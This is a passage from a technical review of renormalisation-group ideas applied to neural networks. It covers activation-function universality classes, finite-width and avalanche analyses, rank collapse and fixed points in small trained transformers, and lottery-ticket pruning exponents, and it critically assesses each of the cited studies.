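Tanh and sine do have a scale, because they bend away from a straight line as z grows. For tanh, g(K) is about K − 2K² when K is small. At C_W = 1 each layer therefore removes about 2K², so K ≈ 1/(2ℓ) at large depth ℓ, or about 0.01 at layer 50. For sine each layer removes about K², so K ≈ 1/ℓ. The two functions have the same exponent but different prefactors, just as two-dimensional lattices have the same percolation exponents but different thresholds. Any smooth function with σ(0) = 0 and a nonzero slope at zero has a fixed point at K = 0, but K decays towards it only if the K² term is negative. Roberts and Yaida find that fewer of the function's Taylor coefficients matter as the network gets deeper, which is an example of irrelevant details fading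 under a renormalisation-group flow.

SWISH and GELU are smooth relatives of ReLU. Their K² term is positive, so the flow moves away from zero variance. Each has a second fixed point, which for SWISH attracts variances from below and repels those from above, and for GELU does the reverse. The sigmoid has no critical setting because it would need a negative bias variance. Subtracting ½ from it gives a rescaled tanh, which has a critical setting, so a constant shift can change a function's class.

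In *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, Lesser and Chowdhury (2026) move gradually between classes by randomly giving each neuron either tanh or SWISH, which makes g a weighted average of the two. When 32/35 of the neurons (about 91%) use SWISH, the K² terms should cancel and the variance should stay constant with depth. This calculation assumes a small input variance. In simulations with 500 neurons per layer, the balance point was about 83% SWISH for an input variance of 1 and about 89% for 0.05. Mixing tanh into ReLU gives no such balance because ReLU has no K² term to offset the one from tanh, so even a small share of tanh neurons puts the network in the zero-variance class if it is deep enough.

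### Depth divided by width

At finite width, the layer average of σ(z)² varies from one network to another, and the variation accumulates with depth. Roberts and Yaida calculate that the variance of K across networks, divided by K², is to leading order 5ℓ/n for ReLU, 2ℓ/n for a linear network and 2ℓ/(3n) for tanh. In a network with 50 layers of 500 neurons, this ratio is about 0.5 for ReLU and 0.07 for tanh, so K typically differs from its average by about 70% and 26% respectively. The ratio grows in proportion to ℓ/n in both classes, but the coefficient depends on the function. These corrections are relevant in the RG sense, because adding layers takes a network further from the infinitely wide one. The expansion stops being reliable when depth approaches width.

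Because networks vary, their average can also differ from what happens in a typical network. Suppose each layer multiplies a distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average distance over many networks stays the same, but a typical network has about as many layers of each kind, so its distance shrinks by about 1% every two layers (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, uses this difference to resolve a dispute about whether finite width moves the critical setting. Finite width moves it in opposite directions for the average and for a typical network.

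Caesar works on the "edge of chaos", which requires only χ⊥ = 1 and so gives tanh a line of settings instead of a single point. On that line, at width 64 and a bias variance of 0.05, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output. The mean was 1.6 because a few networks had huge gradients. Increasing C_W from 1.76 to 1.88 raised the median to 0.83.

The finite-width correction made little difference in training tests. Caesar trained tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. Networks initialised at C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, the critical values for tanh in the table, reached 71% accuracy on average. Those initialised further along the uncorrected edge of chaos, with a rescaled first layer, reached 89%. Adding the finite-width correction gave 90%, a difference within the error. These networks are deeper than they are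 wide, and for such networks the infinite-width calculation predicts the best starting point poorly.

### A fixed point in the space of functions

*Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a broader way to treat finite-width corrections. Random weights produce a probability distribution over functions, which becomes Gaussian at infinite width. The proposal is to treat this Gaussian limit as an RG fixed point and the finite-width corrections as departures from it, some relevant and some irrelevant.

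Their calculations cover much less than this. For a single layer of N random ReLU neurons, they find that the error in the kernel shrinks as N^−1/2. The kernel measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. The fourth cumulant of the output shrinks as 1/N, as in the central limit theorem. They also recover the critical weight variance of 2/n for ReLU.

The rest is a proposal. They draw a flow for a coupling g using the formula yg − ag², which they chose as an illustration and did not derive from a network. They suggest that convolutional networks, transformers and other architectures might share universality classes, and that training changes the couplings, but they calculate neither. They also concede that coarse-graining in function space still needs a definition. Without one, nobody can work out which departures grow under it. Making a network wider shows how fast the corrections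 shrink with width, but it doesn't coarse-grain any given network.

### Avalanches

In the infinite-width recursion, K changes smoothly with depth, but at finite width it also fluctuates from layer to layer. *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025) derives a second classification from these fluctuations. An avalanche is a run of consecutive layers in which K stays above a small threshold. Its duration D is the number of layers in the run, and its size S is the sum of K over those layers. Near criticality, the probabilities of size and duration fall as S^−τ_s and D^−τ_d, and the average size of an avalanche of duration D grows as D^γ.

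The prediction uses the Taylor series σ(z)² = c₀ + c₁z + c₂z² + …. The variance of the jitter has one part proportional to c₁²K and another proportional to K². If c₁ is zero, the jitter is proportional to K, so the logarithm of K follows a random walk with steps of a constant typical size. The exponents (τ_s, τ_d, γ) are then (4/3, 3/2, 3/2). If the c₁ part dominates, and c₀ and the bias variance are small enough, the exponents are (3/2, 2, 2). These are the values for directed percolation, a standard model of activity that spreads or dies out.

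Any smooth function with σ(0) = 0 has c₁ = 0. By this argument, tanh and SWISH have the same avalanche exponents near zero variance, although Roberts and Yaida put them in different classes. A network's universality class therefore depends on which quantity one tracks.

Ghavasieh tested the theory by simulating the noisy recursion, without weight matrices, for 200 million steps at a width of 1,000. Two specially constructed activation functions gave the two predicted sets of exponents. Earlier simulations of full tanh networks also support the random-walk class, with exponents of (1.33, 1.53, 1.58). Caesar obtains that class's size and duration exponents, 4/3 and 3/2, for avalanches in the distance between two inputs.

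The evidence for the directed-percolation class is weaker. Its test function has c₀ = 10⁻²⁰, c₁ = 10⁻³ and c₂ = 1. Taken literally, these coefficients make σ(z)² negative for nearly all z between −0.001 and 0, which is impossible for the square of a real number. In any real activation function c₁ equals 2σ(0)σ′(0), so these values would require a slope of five million at zero. The simulation shows that the recursion can produce both classes, but not that a usable network can belong to the directed-percolation class.

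### Classes and learned features

An engineer can use these classes to predict which architectures will carry signals in similar ways before training. None of these works shows that a network's class predicts which features it learns.

A network's class alone cannot determine the features it learns, because the definition of the class leaves out the training data. A tanh network that will learn to recognise digits and one that will learn to recognise clothing start in the same class but need different features. The definition also leaves out the seed, so the classes cannot help decide whether two seeds lead to the same features.

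The classes become exact in the infinite-width limit, but Roberts and Yaida show that, in their set-up, the internal representations of an infinitely wide network do not change during gradient-based training. Features can therefore develop only through finite-width corrections. Later chapters of their book analyse these corrections for the scale-invariant and zero-variance classes, but how far representations can move is a separate question from what features they come to contain.

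Lesser and Chowdhury go furthest in linking classes to training, writing that their transition has "direct consequences for learned representations". They trained networks with two hidden layers on images of digits and clothing, and found the best test performance at an intermediate mixture of tanh and SWISH. The optimum was close to the predicted balance point for digits and further from it for clothing. In a second experiment, they gave half of the training images random labels. Networks near the balance point peaked sooner than those with mostly SWISH neurons, and held their accuracy longer than those with mostly tanh neurons. Lesser and Chowdhury measured loss, accuracy and memorisation, but did not compare the features inside the networks. Even the link between accuracy and criticality is uncertain in the first experiment, because they say shallow networks gain little from tuning the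 mixture.

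## Layers of trained residual networks and transformers as coarse-graining steps

Depth already served as the RG scale in the Boltzmann machines and the random networks. In two papers from June and July 2026, Parviz Haggi-Mani and Irina Rish applied this idea to small trained networks built like language models. They treat each layer as one coarse-graining step, and a run of layers that hardly change the representation as a fixed point.

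Both papers use residual networks. Each layer, or block, computes a correction and adds it to its input, x → x + f(x), so the network keeps one vector for each position and updates it at every layer. In a transformer, the first part of the correction comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network that processes each position separately.

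### Rank collapse in a network without attention

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, studied networks without attention. Attention mixes positions by design, so a network that has it might merge information regardless of the task. They argue that any coarse-graining in a network without attention must come from training.

Their network has six blocks and a vector of 64 numbers at each position. The data are sequences of 64 symbols, or tokens, from an alphabet of 16. A Markov chain generates each sequence, so the probabilities for the next token depend only on the current one. The chain's correlation length is ξ = −1/ln|λ₂|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. It is 1.2 tokens in one of the two chains they used and 6.7 in the other. Haggi-Mani and Rish replaced 15% of the tokens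 with zeros and trained the network to predict the original tokens, for 10,000 steps of 32 new sequences each.

The effective rank measures how many directions the representations occupy at a given layer. It is calculated from the singular values σ of a matrix that stacks the vectors from all positions, where each singular value gives the strength of one independent direction. With p_i = σ_i / Σσ, the effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), which equals k when k directions are equally strong and the rest are zero.

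Before training, the effective rank was about 16 at the input and 15 at the last layer. After training on the short chain, it fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer, a "rank collapse". Part of the collapse came late and suddenly. At the third layer, the effective rank was still near 8 at step 8,000 but dropped to 3.4 by step 10,000. On the long chain, the effective rank stayed between about 8 and 11 at every layer. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards what is irrelevant to prediction and keeps what is relevant, as an RG step would.

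Their other measure, kernel drift, compares neighbouring layers. The kernel at a layer records how similar each pair of positions is there, and the drift is 1 minus the centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two kernels match up to overall scale. On the long chain the drift was 0.56 between the first and second layers and 0.38 between the fifth and sixth, but at most 0.004 at each of the three steps in between. They interpret this plateau as a fixed point because the blocks there barely change the geometry. A smooth flow would have spread the change over all the layers, so they say the network implements the outcome of an RG flow rather than the flow itself. In July they took the stronger position that the sequence of layers executes such a flow.

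### What the training could see

The June experiment can't test relevance to prediction. Without attention, every masked position is the same vector of zeros, so the best possible prediction is the overall frequency of each token. Haggi-Mani and Rish point this out but still attribute the difference in rank to the correlation length.

Haggi-Mani and Rish measured rank at unmasked positions, but the loss counts only masked ones, so the network was never trained to produce any output at the positions they measured. Apart from sampling noise, the chain can affect training only through its token frequencies, which are nearly equal in the short chain and concentrated on a few tokens in the long one. The network also has no attention or information about position, so the 4,096 positions in the test set contain at most 16 distinct vectors, one for each token. The paper lists two related limitations,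 a 29% gap in rank between the chains at the input and the absence of masking at test time.

Effective rank can also fall without any loss of information, because it is computed here without first subtracting the average vector. For example, 16 perpendicular vectors of length 1 have an effective rank of 16. If we add to each of them the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to all 16, the effective rank drops to 3.8, although the differences between the vectors don't change. A block that adds the same vector to every representation would therefore produce some collapse. This can't be the whole explanation, since the kernel drift is unaffected by such a shift and still shows a change in the early layers.

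The plateau has a similar weakness because CKA ignores rotations and overall scaling. A block that doubled every vector would have zero drift even though it changed them all. On the short chain, the effective rank kept falling from 3.4 to 2.2 across the layers that Haggi-Mani and Rish call the plateau.

### Attention as a perturbation

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, put one attention head into each block of the same network and asked what it does to the fixed point. Let x* be a fixed point of the MLP block, so that f(x*) = 0. Adding attention A changes the block to

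x → x + A(x) + f(x + A(x)).

Suppose this moves the fixed point by a small amount δ. Expanding to first order in δ gives

δ = −M*⁻¹(a + b), with a = A(x*) and b = f(x* + a).

Here a + b is the new block's correction at the old fixed point. M* is the Jacobian of that correction, the matrix that turns a small change in the block's input into the resulting change in the correction. Along a direction with eigenvalue ν, the fixed point shifts by the component of a + b in that direction divided by −ν. Each further block multiplies a small departure from the new fixed point along that direction by approximately 1 + ν.

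Attention is relevant if |1 + ν| > 1 for some eigenvalue ν, because departures in that direction grow. It is irrelevant if |1 + ν| < 1 for every ν, because all departures then shrink. For real eigenvalues, this means that ν lies between −2 and 0. With ν = −0.5, each block halves a departure and the fixed point moves by twice the push. With ν = −0.01, a departure shrinks by only 1% per block and the fixed point moves by a hundred times the push, so the assumption of a small shift probably fails. With ν = 0.1, a departure grows by 77% over six blocks.

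The terms fit loosely because a physicist who asks whether a coupling is relevant adds it to the system and keeps the RG step the same. Here attention is part of the step, so adding it is more like changing the rule for removing spins. The eigenvalues show whether the new step has a stable fixed point, not whether a small amount of attention would grow in importance with depth.

Haggi-Mani and Rish did not compute the eigenvalues. They write that perturbing the network along the eigenvectors is not currently tractable, and they infer relevance from other measurements. The matrix would have 4,096 rows (64 positions times 64 numbers). Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed every eigenvalue of matrices of that size for all 32 layers of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the matrix alone therefore does not prevent the calculation,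 but the fixed point would have to be located first.

### What the networks with attention did

On the short chain, attention made almost no difference to the loss (2.767 nats with it, 2.766 without). On the long chain, the MLP network reached 2.230, slightly worse than 2.213, the lowest loss possible without context, and the transformer reached 2.018. Haggi-Mani and Rish therefore call attention irrelevant for the short chain and relevant for the long one. But we would expect this result without RG, because attention is the only part of the network that can use context, and only the long chain has much context to use.

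The effective ranks, set beside those from June, contain a surprise:

| Network | Chain | Input | After block 1 | After block 3 | After block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP only, June | short | 14.4 | 13.6 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| MLP only, July | short | 15.4 | 14.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| MLP only, June | long | 11.2 | 8–11 | 8–11 | 8–11 |
| MLP only, July | long | 12.7 | 11.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| with attention, July | short | 15.5 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
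| with attention, July | long | 12.9 | 25.4 | 26.8 | 24.0 |

The central finding of the June paper was that the MLP network did not collapse on the long chain, but in the July paper it did. The architecture, training settings and correlation length were the same, and the token frequencies had almost exactly the same entropy. Haggi-Mani and Rish repeat the June result in the introduction to the July paper and do not explain the discrepancy. This is the closest the two papers come to testing a separately trained copy of the network, and the copy gave the opposite result.

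Their first prediction was that irrelevant attention would leave both the loss and the geometry of the representations much as they were. At layer 5, the CKA between the MLP network and the transformer was only 0.10 on the short chain, where attention is supposed to be irrelevant, and 0.34 on the long chain, where it is supposed to be relevant. Haggi-Mani and Rish reply that the difference on the short chain has no functional significance, because the two networks have the same loss. That is reasonable as a statement about performance, but it gives up the geometric half of the prediction. (A second measure of distance, which also depends on scale, did come out larger on the long chain.)

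Three further experiments looked inside the transformer:

- Switching off the attention head in the first block moved the long-chain transformer's CKA with the MLP network up by 0.119. No other head moved it by more than 0.027. Haggi-Mani and Rish concede that this may only reflect the first head's position, since it receives the raw input.
- As sequences grew from 16 to 128 tokens, the effective rank of the long-chain attention patterns rose as a power of the length, with exponents between 0.31 and 0.43. On the short chain the exponent was close to zero in the deeper layers.
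- They nudged the first token along each eigenvector of the transition table and fitted how many layers the disturbance took to fade. On the long chain this varied from 1.3 to 6.8 layers in the transformer but only from 1.8 to 2.3 in the MLP network.

The chain's slowest patterns were expected to take the longest to fade, but the correlation was only 0.44. One fast pattern (eigenvalue 0.14) lasted 6.6 layers, while a slow one (0.81) lasted 4.0. Haggi-Mani and Rish attribute this to each nudge exciting a mixture of the network's own directions. A bigger difficulty is that all the fitted disturbances faded, whereas disturbances along a relevant direction grow. The fits excluded any disturbance that rose at first, which is where a relevant direction would have shown up.

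### Whether the layers repeat one step

An RG flow repeats the same step, but each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so the eigenvalues of a single block may not show whether a departure grows across layers. For example, one block might double the second coordinate of a departure, move it to the first place and delete the rest, while another does the reverse. Applied twice, either block removes every departure, and all its eigenvalues ν are −1, well inside the irrelevant range. But if the two blocks alternate, the first coordinate grows fourfold every two blocks. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge that the layers do not share weights, and they treat one layer as one repetition only as an approximation, which they expect to hold on the plateau.

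Some larger trained networks come close to this approximation. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for DINOv2, a vision transformer, using just two different blocks, each applied several times. The substitute approximated the original's representations layer by layer and kept 96% of its accuracy on an image-recognition test. Swapping layers within the group that one block replaces did little harm, but swapping layers between the two groups badly degraded the network. This suggests two successive rules, each repeated, rather than a single flow. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues also warn that layers with similar representations don't necessarily perform the same operation.

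The evidence from language models is mixed. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, examined more than 30 models and found that different blocks tend to stretch the same directions after training, but not before. Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether the directions one layer writes to most strongly are those the next layer reads most strongly, and found an overlap close to chance. These results can both be true, but neither shows that the layers repeat the same step. A cleaner place to look for an RG flow would be a network that applies one block repeatedly, like the one in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (2026). *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) instead defines the flow over training steps, within each layer's weights, rather than over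 depth.

Residual connections raise a separate doubt about the plateau. A block that adds only a small correction leaves its input nearly unchanged whether or not it has learned anything, so it would look the same as a block at a fixed point. In an untrained copy of OLMo 3 7B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that almost every layer after the first had eigenvalues 1 + ν clustered near 1, so it barely altered a small disturbance. Haggi-Mani and Rish describe the middle blocks of their June network as approximate identity maps that training left alone because reducing the loss did not require changing them. On the short chain, the drift between those layers was near zero from the start of training.

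### Whether anything is removed

The vector at each position has 64 numbers at every layer, so no layer removes a variable. Haggi-Mani and Rish instead use effective rank to measure the number of active degrees of freedom. This is a fair substitute if the rank falls because the network has merged distinct inputs. But on the long chain, the transformer's effective rank nearly doubled in the first block and then stayed high, so by their measure it did the opposite of coarse-graining.

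Fernando and Guitchounts provide better evidence that large language models discard something. They multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to see how many independent small changes to the input still affect the final representation. The effective number was 6.7 out of 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 out of 2,560 for Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 out of 4,096 for OLMo 3 7B. It was about 326 for the untrained OLMo, so some narrowing existed before training, which then reduced the number roughly eightfold. But they calculated each Jacobian for a single token in isolation, so the figures leave out everything that attention carries between tokens.

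Their work also casts doubt on the eigenvalue test. In the middle layers of Llama, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues 1 + ν had a magnitude above 1. Under a criterion that requires only one such direction, all of those layers would therefore count as relevant, if the criterion applied away from a fixed point. When Fernando and Guitchounts made the Jacobians' eigenvectors perpendicular without changing the eigenvalues, the number of surviving directions in Llama rose from 7 to 45. The narrowing therefore depends on how the eigenvectors overlap, which cannot be determined from the eigenvalues.

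### A fixed point for every input

If every input ended at the same point x*, the network would give the same answer to all of them. That is acceptable for the masked tokens in the June experiment, where one answer is the best available. But this can't be happening in the long-chain transformer, because its loss shows that the final layer still carries information about the context. Haggi-Mani and Rish nevertheless describe different inputs as different starting points that all flow towards the same x*. In the vision transformers that Jacobs and colleagues studied, inputs of different classes converged on different regions.

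Physics avoids this problem because a fixed point of the RG is a probability distribution, specified by its couplings, and individual snapshots of a magnet at the fixed point still differ from one another. By analogy, the statistics of a network's representations could stop changing while different inputs kept different representations. The test for relevance would then have to track deviations in those statistics, whereas the Jacobian at x* tracks deviations of a single representation.

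### Comparisons across trained models

Neither paper by Haggi-Mani and Rish compares fixed points or relevant directions across networks trained with different seeds. They compare two architectures and two kinds of chain, but only through loss, rank, CKA and fading times. Universality would require different trained networks to share the same fixed point and eigenvalues. In the July paper, Haggi-Mani and Rish call this "a much stronger claim, and one we do not make here".

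In *Latent Object Permanence*, Alpay and Kilictas (2026) suggest that several language models might change abruptly at the same relative depth. They measured how unevenly each representation spreads over its coordinates, on a scale from 0 to almost 1, and report a jump about 42% of the way through the layers. The average rose from 0.69 to 0.90 in a model with 30 billion parameters and from 0.63 to 0.81 in one with 11 billion, while smaller models stayed below 0.75. They interpret the jump as a phase transition in an RG flow, but two models can't establish a universal depth. The measure also depends on the choice of coordinate axes, and a few unusually large coordinates could raise it on their own.

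The broadest comparison does not invoke the RG. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), Song, Li and colleagues ran 96 long documents through eight trained models from five families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reduced each document's representation at each layer to two numbers. The first, u, measures how far the document's average lies from that of the other documents, relative to the spread of its own tokens. The second, d_C, is roughly the number of directions in which its tokens vary.

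All eight models moved into one small region, around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117, within the first few layers and stayed there. They typically differed from the group's centre by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 2 to 25 for untrained networks that shared an initialisation scheme but differed in architecture. Of 156 untrained runs, 148 drifted mostly towards one of two extremes, where either the tokens of a document became nearly identical or the documents became hard to tell apart.

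Song and colleagues fitted an equation for how the two numbers change from layer to layer. Near the shared endpoint, trained models are pulled back toward it in both directions, while untrained models are pushed away in one. The endpoint of the trained models resembles a stable fixed point of statistics rather than of single inputs, and documents remain distinguishable there. The pull shrinks differences by only about 1% per layer, or roughly 28% over 30 layers, and is smaller than the random variation between layers. In another model, Pythia-1.4B, training brought the deep layers into this region abruptly, between steps 256 and 512. The model settled at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27, but its inputs were much shorter, so this endpoint is not directly comparable with the shared one.

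Five of the eight models belong to the Qwen series, so the eight are not fully independent. Still, an aggregate description of the layers came out nearly the same across different seeds, data and architectures. Song and colleagues chose u and d_C so that rotating a model's representations leaves both unchanged. Two models could therefore share an endpoint even if they represent quite different properties of the text.

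## Pruning weights, and which sparse subnetworks transfer

Pruning tests for shared structure more directly than the summary statistics that Song and colleagues measured. Researchers remove most of the weights from a network trained on one task, then check whether the remaining sparse network also works for another task. *Universality of Winning Tickets* (Redman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argued that the standard pruning procedure is an RG scheme, and that its exponents could be used to predict which sparse networks will transfer.

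### Lottery tickets

Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in a 2019 paper. Under this hypothesis, a large network with random starting weights contains a sparse subnetwork that matches the full network's accuracy when trained on its own for the same number of steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

The usual way to find one is iterative magnitude pruning. Hassan (2023), in *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group*, sets out the steps:

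1. Train the network.
2. Delete the smallest few per cent of the remaining weights, ignoring their signs.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their starting values.
4. Repeat.

Pruning 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves 11% after ten rounds. The mask is the list of weights that remain. In larger networks, step 3 usually rewinds the weights to an early point in training, because resetting them to their initial values does not produce winning tickets.

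A ticket is a mask and the starting weights that go with it. Prideaux-Ghee (2023), in *Transferability of Winning Lottery Tickets in Neural Network Differential Equation Solvers*, stresses that the mask is specific to those weights, and that replacing them with fresh random weights lowers the accuracy.

Every round requires a full training run, so a ticket that worked for several tasks would save a lot of computation. By 2022 several groups had successfully transferred tickets between tasks, but the only way to learn whether two tasks could share a ticket was to try it. Redman and colleagues hoped to replace these trials with a calculation.

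### The argument that pruning is an RG step

They begin with a dictionary between magnets and networks:

| Magnet | Network |
|---|---|
| spins | activations |
| couplings | weights and biases |
| Hamiltonian (energy function) | loss |

A round of pruning replaces the weights θ with Tθ, where T applies the mask and then retrains, just as an RG step replaces the couplings k with new couplings k′. The loss keeps its form. Repeated rounds trace a path through weight space that corresponds to an RG flow.

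The formal part of the argument concerns the projection operator P(s, s′), which specifies how the original spins s determine the coarse spins s′. For instance, if each coarse spin follows the majority in its block, P is 1 when every coarse spin matches its block's majority and 0 otherwise. As in Kadanoff's variational RG, multiplying e^−H(s) by P and summing over the original spins gives e^−H′(s′), where H and H′ are the original and coarse Hamiltonians.

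P must be non-negative, respect the symmetries of the system, and sum to 1 over all s′, which is the trace condition.

For pruning, Redman and colleagues set P to 1 when the new activations are those the pruned and retrained network computes, and to 0 otherwise, so P is never negative. They argue that P respects the symmetry because pruning only removes weights, so the formula for each activation keeps its form until a whole layer is removed. With a fixed random seed and order of training examples, each old set of activations leads to exactly one new set, so P adds up to 1.

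These conditions are too weak to single out a sensible procedure. Deleting the largest weights would also satisfy them, as would deleting weights at random with a fixed seed. In physics, the equation for H′ provides the necessary constraint because it calculates the new couplings by summing over the old spins. Redman and colleagues do not show that the retrained weights satisfy this equation. Pruning also removes couplings rather than spins, so the number of units normally stays the same. The analogy is strongest for retraining, which lets the surviving weights make up for the missing ones, much as the new coupling K′ did in the spin chain.

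Hassan accepts the proof but lists gaps in the comparison. Pruning has no agreed counterpart to the correlation function, and a magnet has one coupling for all pairs of neighbours, whereas every weight in a network has its own value. Weight size also may not be the right way to order weights from fine to coarse. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) reports that subnetworks of the language model BERT did better on later tasks when their masks were found by training than when they were found by magnitude pruning.

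### One exponent per block

If two networks have the same relevant directions under T, the argument goes, they depend on the same weights and should be able to exchange tickets. But these directions lie in a space with millions of dimensions. Redman and colleagues therefore tracked something much simpler, the share of the total remaining weight that sits in each block of layers:

M_i = (sum of |θ| over surviving weights in block i) / (sum of |θ| over all surviving weights).

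Dividing by the total is the rescaling step. If each round multiplies M_i by a constant factor λ_i, then M_i is an eigenfunction of the pruning step and λ_i is its eigenvalue. Networks pruned at different rates can be compared by writing λ_i = c^σ_i, where c is 1/(1 − x) and x is the fraction of weights removed per round. Blocks with positive σ gain share and are called relevant, while blocks with negative σ lose share and are called irrelevant. At 20% pruning per round, c is 1.25, so a block with σ = 0.20 gains 4.6% in share each round.

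The shares add up to one, so when one block gains, another must lose. Any network whose shares change therefore has both kinds of block, whatever its task. For the same reason, the factors cannot stay constant. A block that started with half of the weight and gained 5% per round would hold more than all of it by round 15. Unless every λ_i is 1, the shares can only be approximate eigenfunctions over a limited number of rounds.

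Redman and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that the standard error of λ was below 5% in their image networks. At this pruning rate, a 5% error in λ produces an error of 0.22 in σ, which is as large as nearly every exponent they report for CIFAR. The true errors may be much smaller, but this bound does not establish even the signs of the exponents.

### ResNet-50

The first test used two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and ResNet-50, an image network with four main blocks. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each row of the table comes from one experiment.

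| Starting weights | Task | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | σ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.07 | −0.68 |
| random | CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.16 |

The signs match in all four rows. Redman and colleagues conclude that the two tasks are in similar universality classes. This fits a 2019 finding by Ari Morcos and colleagues that tickets transfer between the tasks.

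The exponents match less well in value than in sign, whereas members of a universality class in physics have the same values. With random starting weights, the last block keeps 22% of its original share after ten rounds on CIFAR-10, but 89% on CIFAR-100. Pre-training on ImageNet reduced the gap in σ₄ from 0.63 to 0.06 but slightly widened the gaps in σ₂ and σ₃. Redman and colleagues suggest that the smaller gap in σ₄ is partly why tickets transfer well after pre-training.

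The architecture alone could produce the shared signs. Later blocks of a ResNet are wider, and Kaiming initialisation gives wider layers smaller starting weights. Pruning the smallest weights across the whole network will therefore tend to remove more from the later blocks, whatever the task. The exponents for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet fall steadily with depth, from 0.45 and 0.30 to 0.08 and −0.24, which is consistent with this explanation. Pruning a network trained on random labels would help show how much of the pattern depends on the task.

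Redman and colleagues also tried the more traditional test of comparing exponents. Over a certain range of densities, a pruned network's error follows a power law, and networks in the same class should share its exponent γ. With random starting weights, their fits gave −0.14 for CIFAR-10, −0.11 for CIFAR-100 and −0.07 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. After one kind of pre-training, the values for CIFAR-10 and SVHN differed by a factor of five. They had only two or three seeds and several free parameters, and they concluded they could not determine the exponents reliably.

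### BERT

BERT has 12 layers of identical shape, and Redman and colleagues calculated exponents for it on ten language tasks. For any given layer, the exponents differed by at most 0.006 between tasks. The first layer's exponents ranged from −0.058 to −0.052, and those of the other layers ranged from −0.010 to 0.018. An exponent of 0.018 changes a layer's share by about 2% once 70% of the weights are pruned. Redman and colleagues suggest that BERT may be near a fixed point, perhaps because its layers learn overlapping features.

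Steady shares are poor evidence for a fixed point. Random deletion removes about the same fraction of every layer, so it would keep the shares steady in any network, even while ruining its performance. BERT's exponents show that magnitude pruning removes nearly equal proportions of each layer, which is unsurprising when the layers have the same shape.

The agreement between tasks is also hard to interpret. All ten runs start from one pre-trained model and, according to a footnote, take their masks from it too. If the masks and starting weights are the same, the shares can differ only through the small changes that training on each task makes. The main text, however, describes tickets found by pruning BERT on the ten tasks separately. The discrepancy matters because whether a ticket transfers depends on the task used to find it. In the original experiments, reported in *The Lottery Ticket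 Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020), tickets found on BERT's own pre-training task, filling in hidden words, transferred to the other tasks at 70% sparsity, while tickets found on the other tasks transferred in a limited way, if at all.

If the masks were shared, the exponents would agree almost automatically. If each task had its own mask, the exponents were nearly identical even though transfer was poor, which would count against the theory. In either case, the results don't support using the exponents to predict transfer.

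Redman and colleagues already knew that tickets transferred in both the image and the language tests, and they included no pair of tasks where transfer fails. They point out that tickets might still transfer between networks with different relevant directions. Therefore, only a pair with matching exponents and no transfer could refute the theory, and they did not look for one.

### Stretching a ticket to fit a deeper network

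Tickets can also move between networks of different depths. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied layers of a ticket to fit a deeper network of the same family, or dropped layers to fit a shallower one. With careful choices, the resulting ticket performed nearly as well as one found directly on the target network. Transfer was weakest for the smallest networks they tried, ResNet-14 and ResNet-20.

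Redman and colleagues calculated exponents for these networks on CIFAR-10, this time averaging three experiments. Each network has three stages, and deeper networks have more blocks per stage. The first stage looked like this:

| Network | Blocks in the stage | Lowest σ | Highest σ | Blocks that do not grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 | none |
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.26 | none |
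| ResNet-32 | 4 | −0.04 | 0.26 | first |
| ResNet-44 | 6 | −0.03 | 0.23 | first and second |
| ResNet-56 | 8 | −0.10 | 0.25 | second |

The small networks here have only growing blocks, while the larger ones also have blocks that hold steady or shrink. A ticket stretched from ResNet-14 to ResNet-56 repeats one growing block eight times, so its weight is distributed across blocks differently than in a ticket found on ResNet-56 itself. Redman and colleagues propose that this mismatch explains the poor transfer. They add that it is probably related to a simpler explanation, that small networks are not expressive enough.

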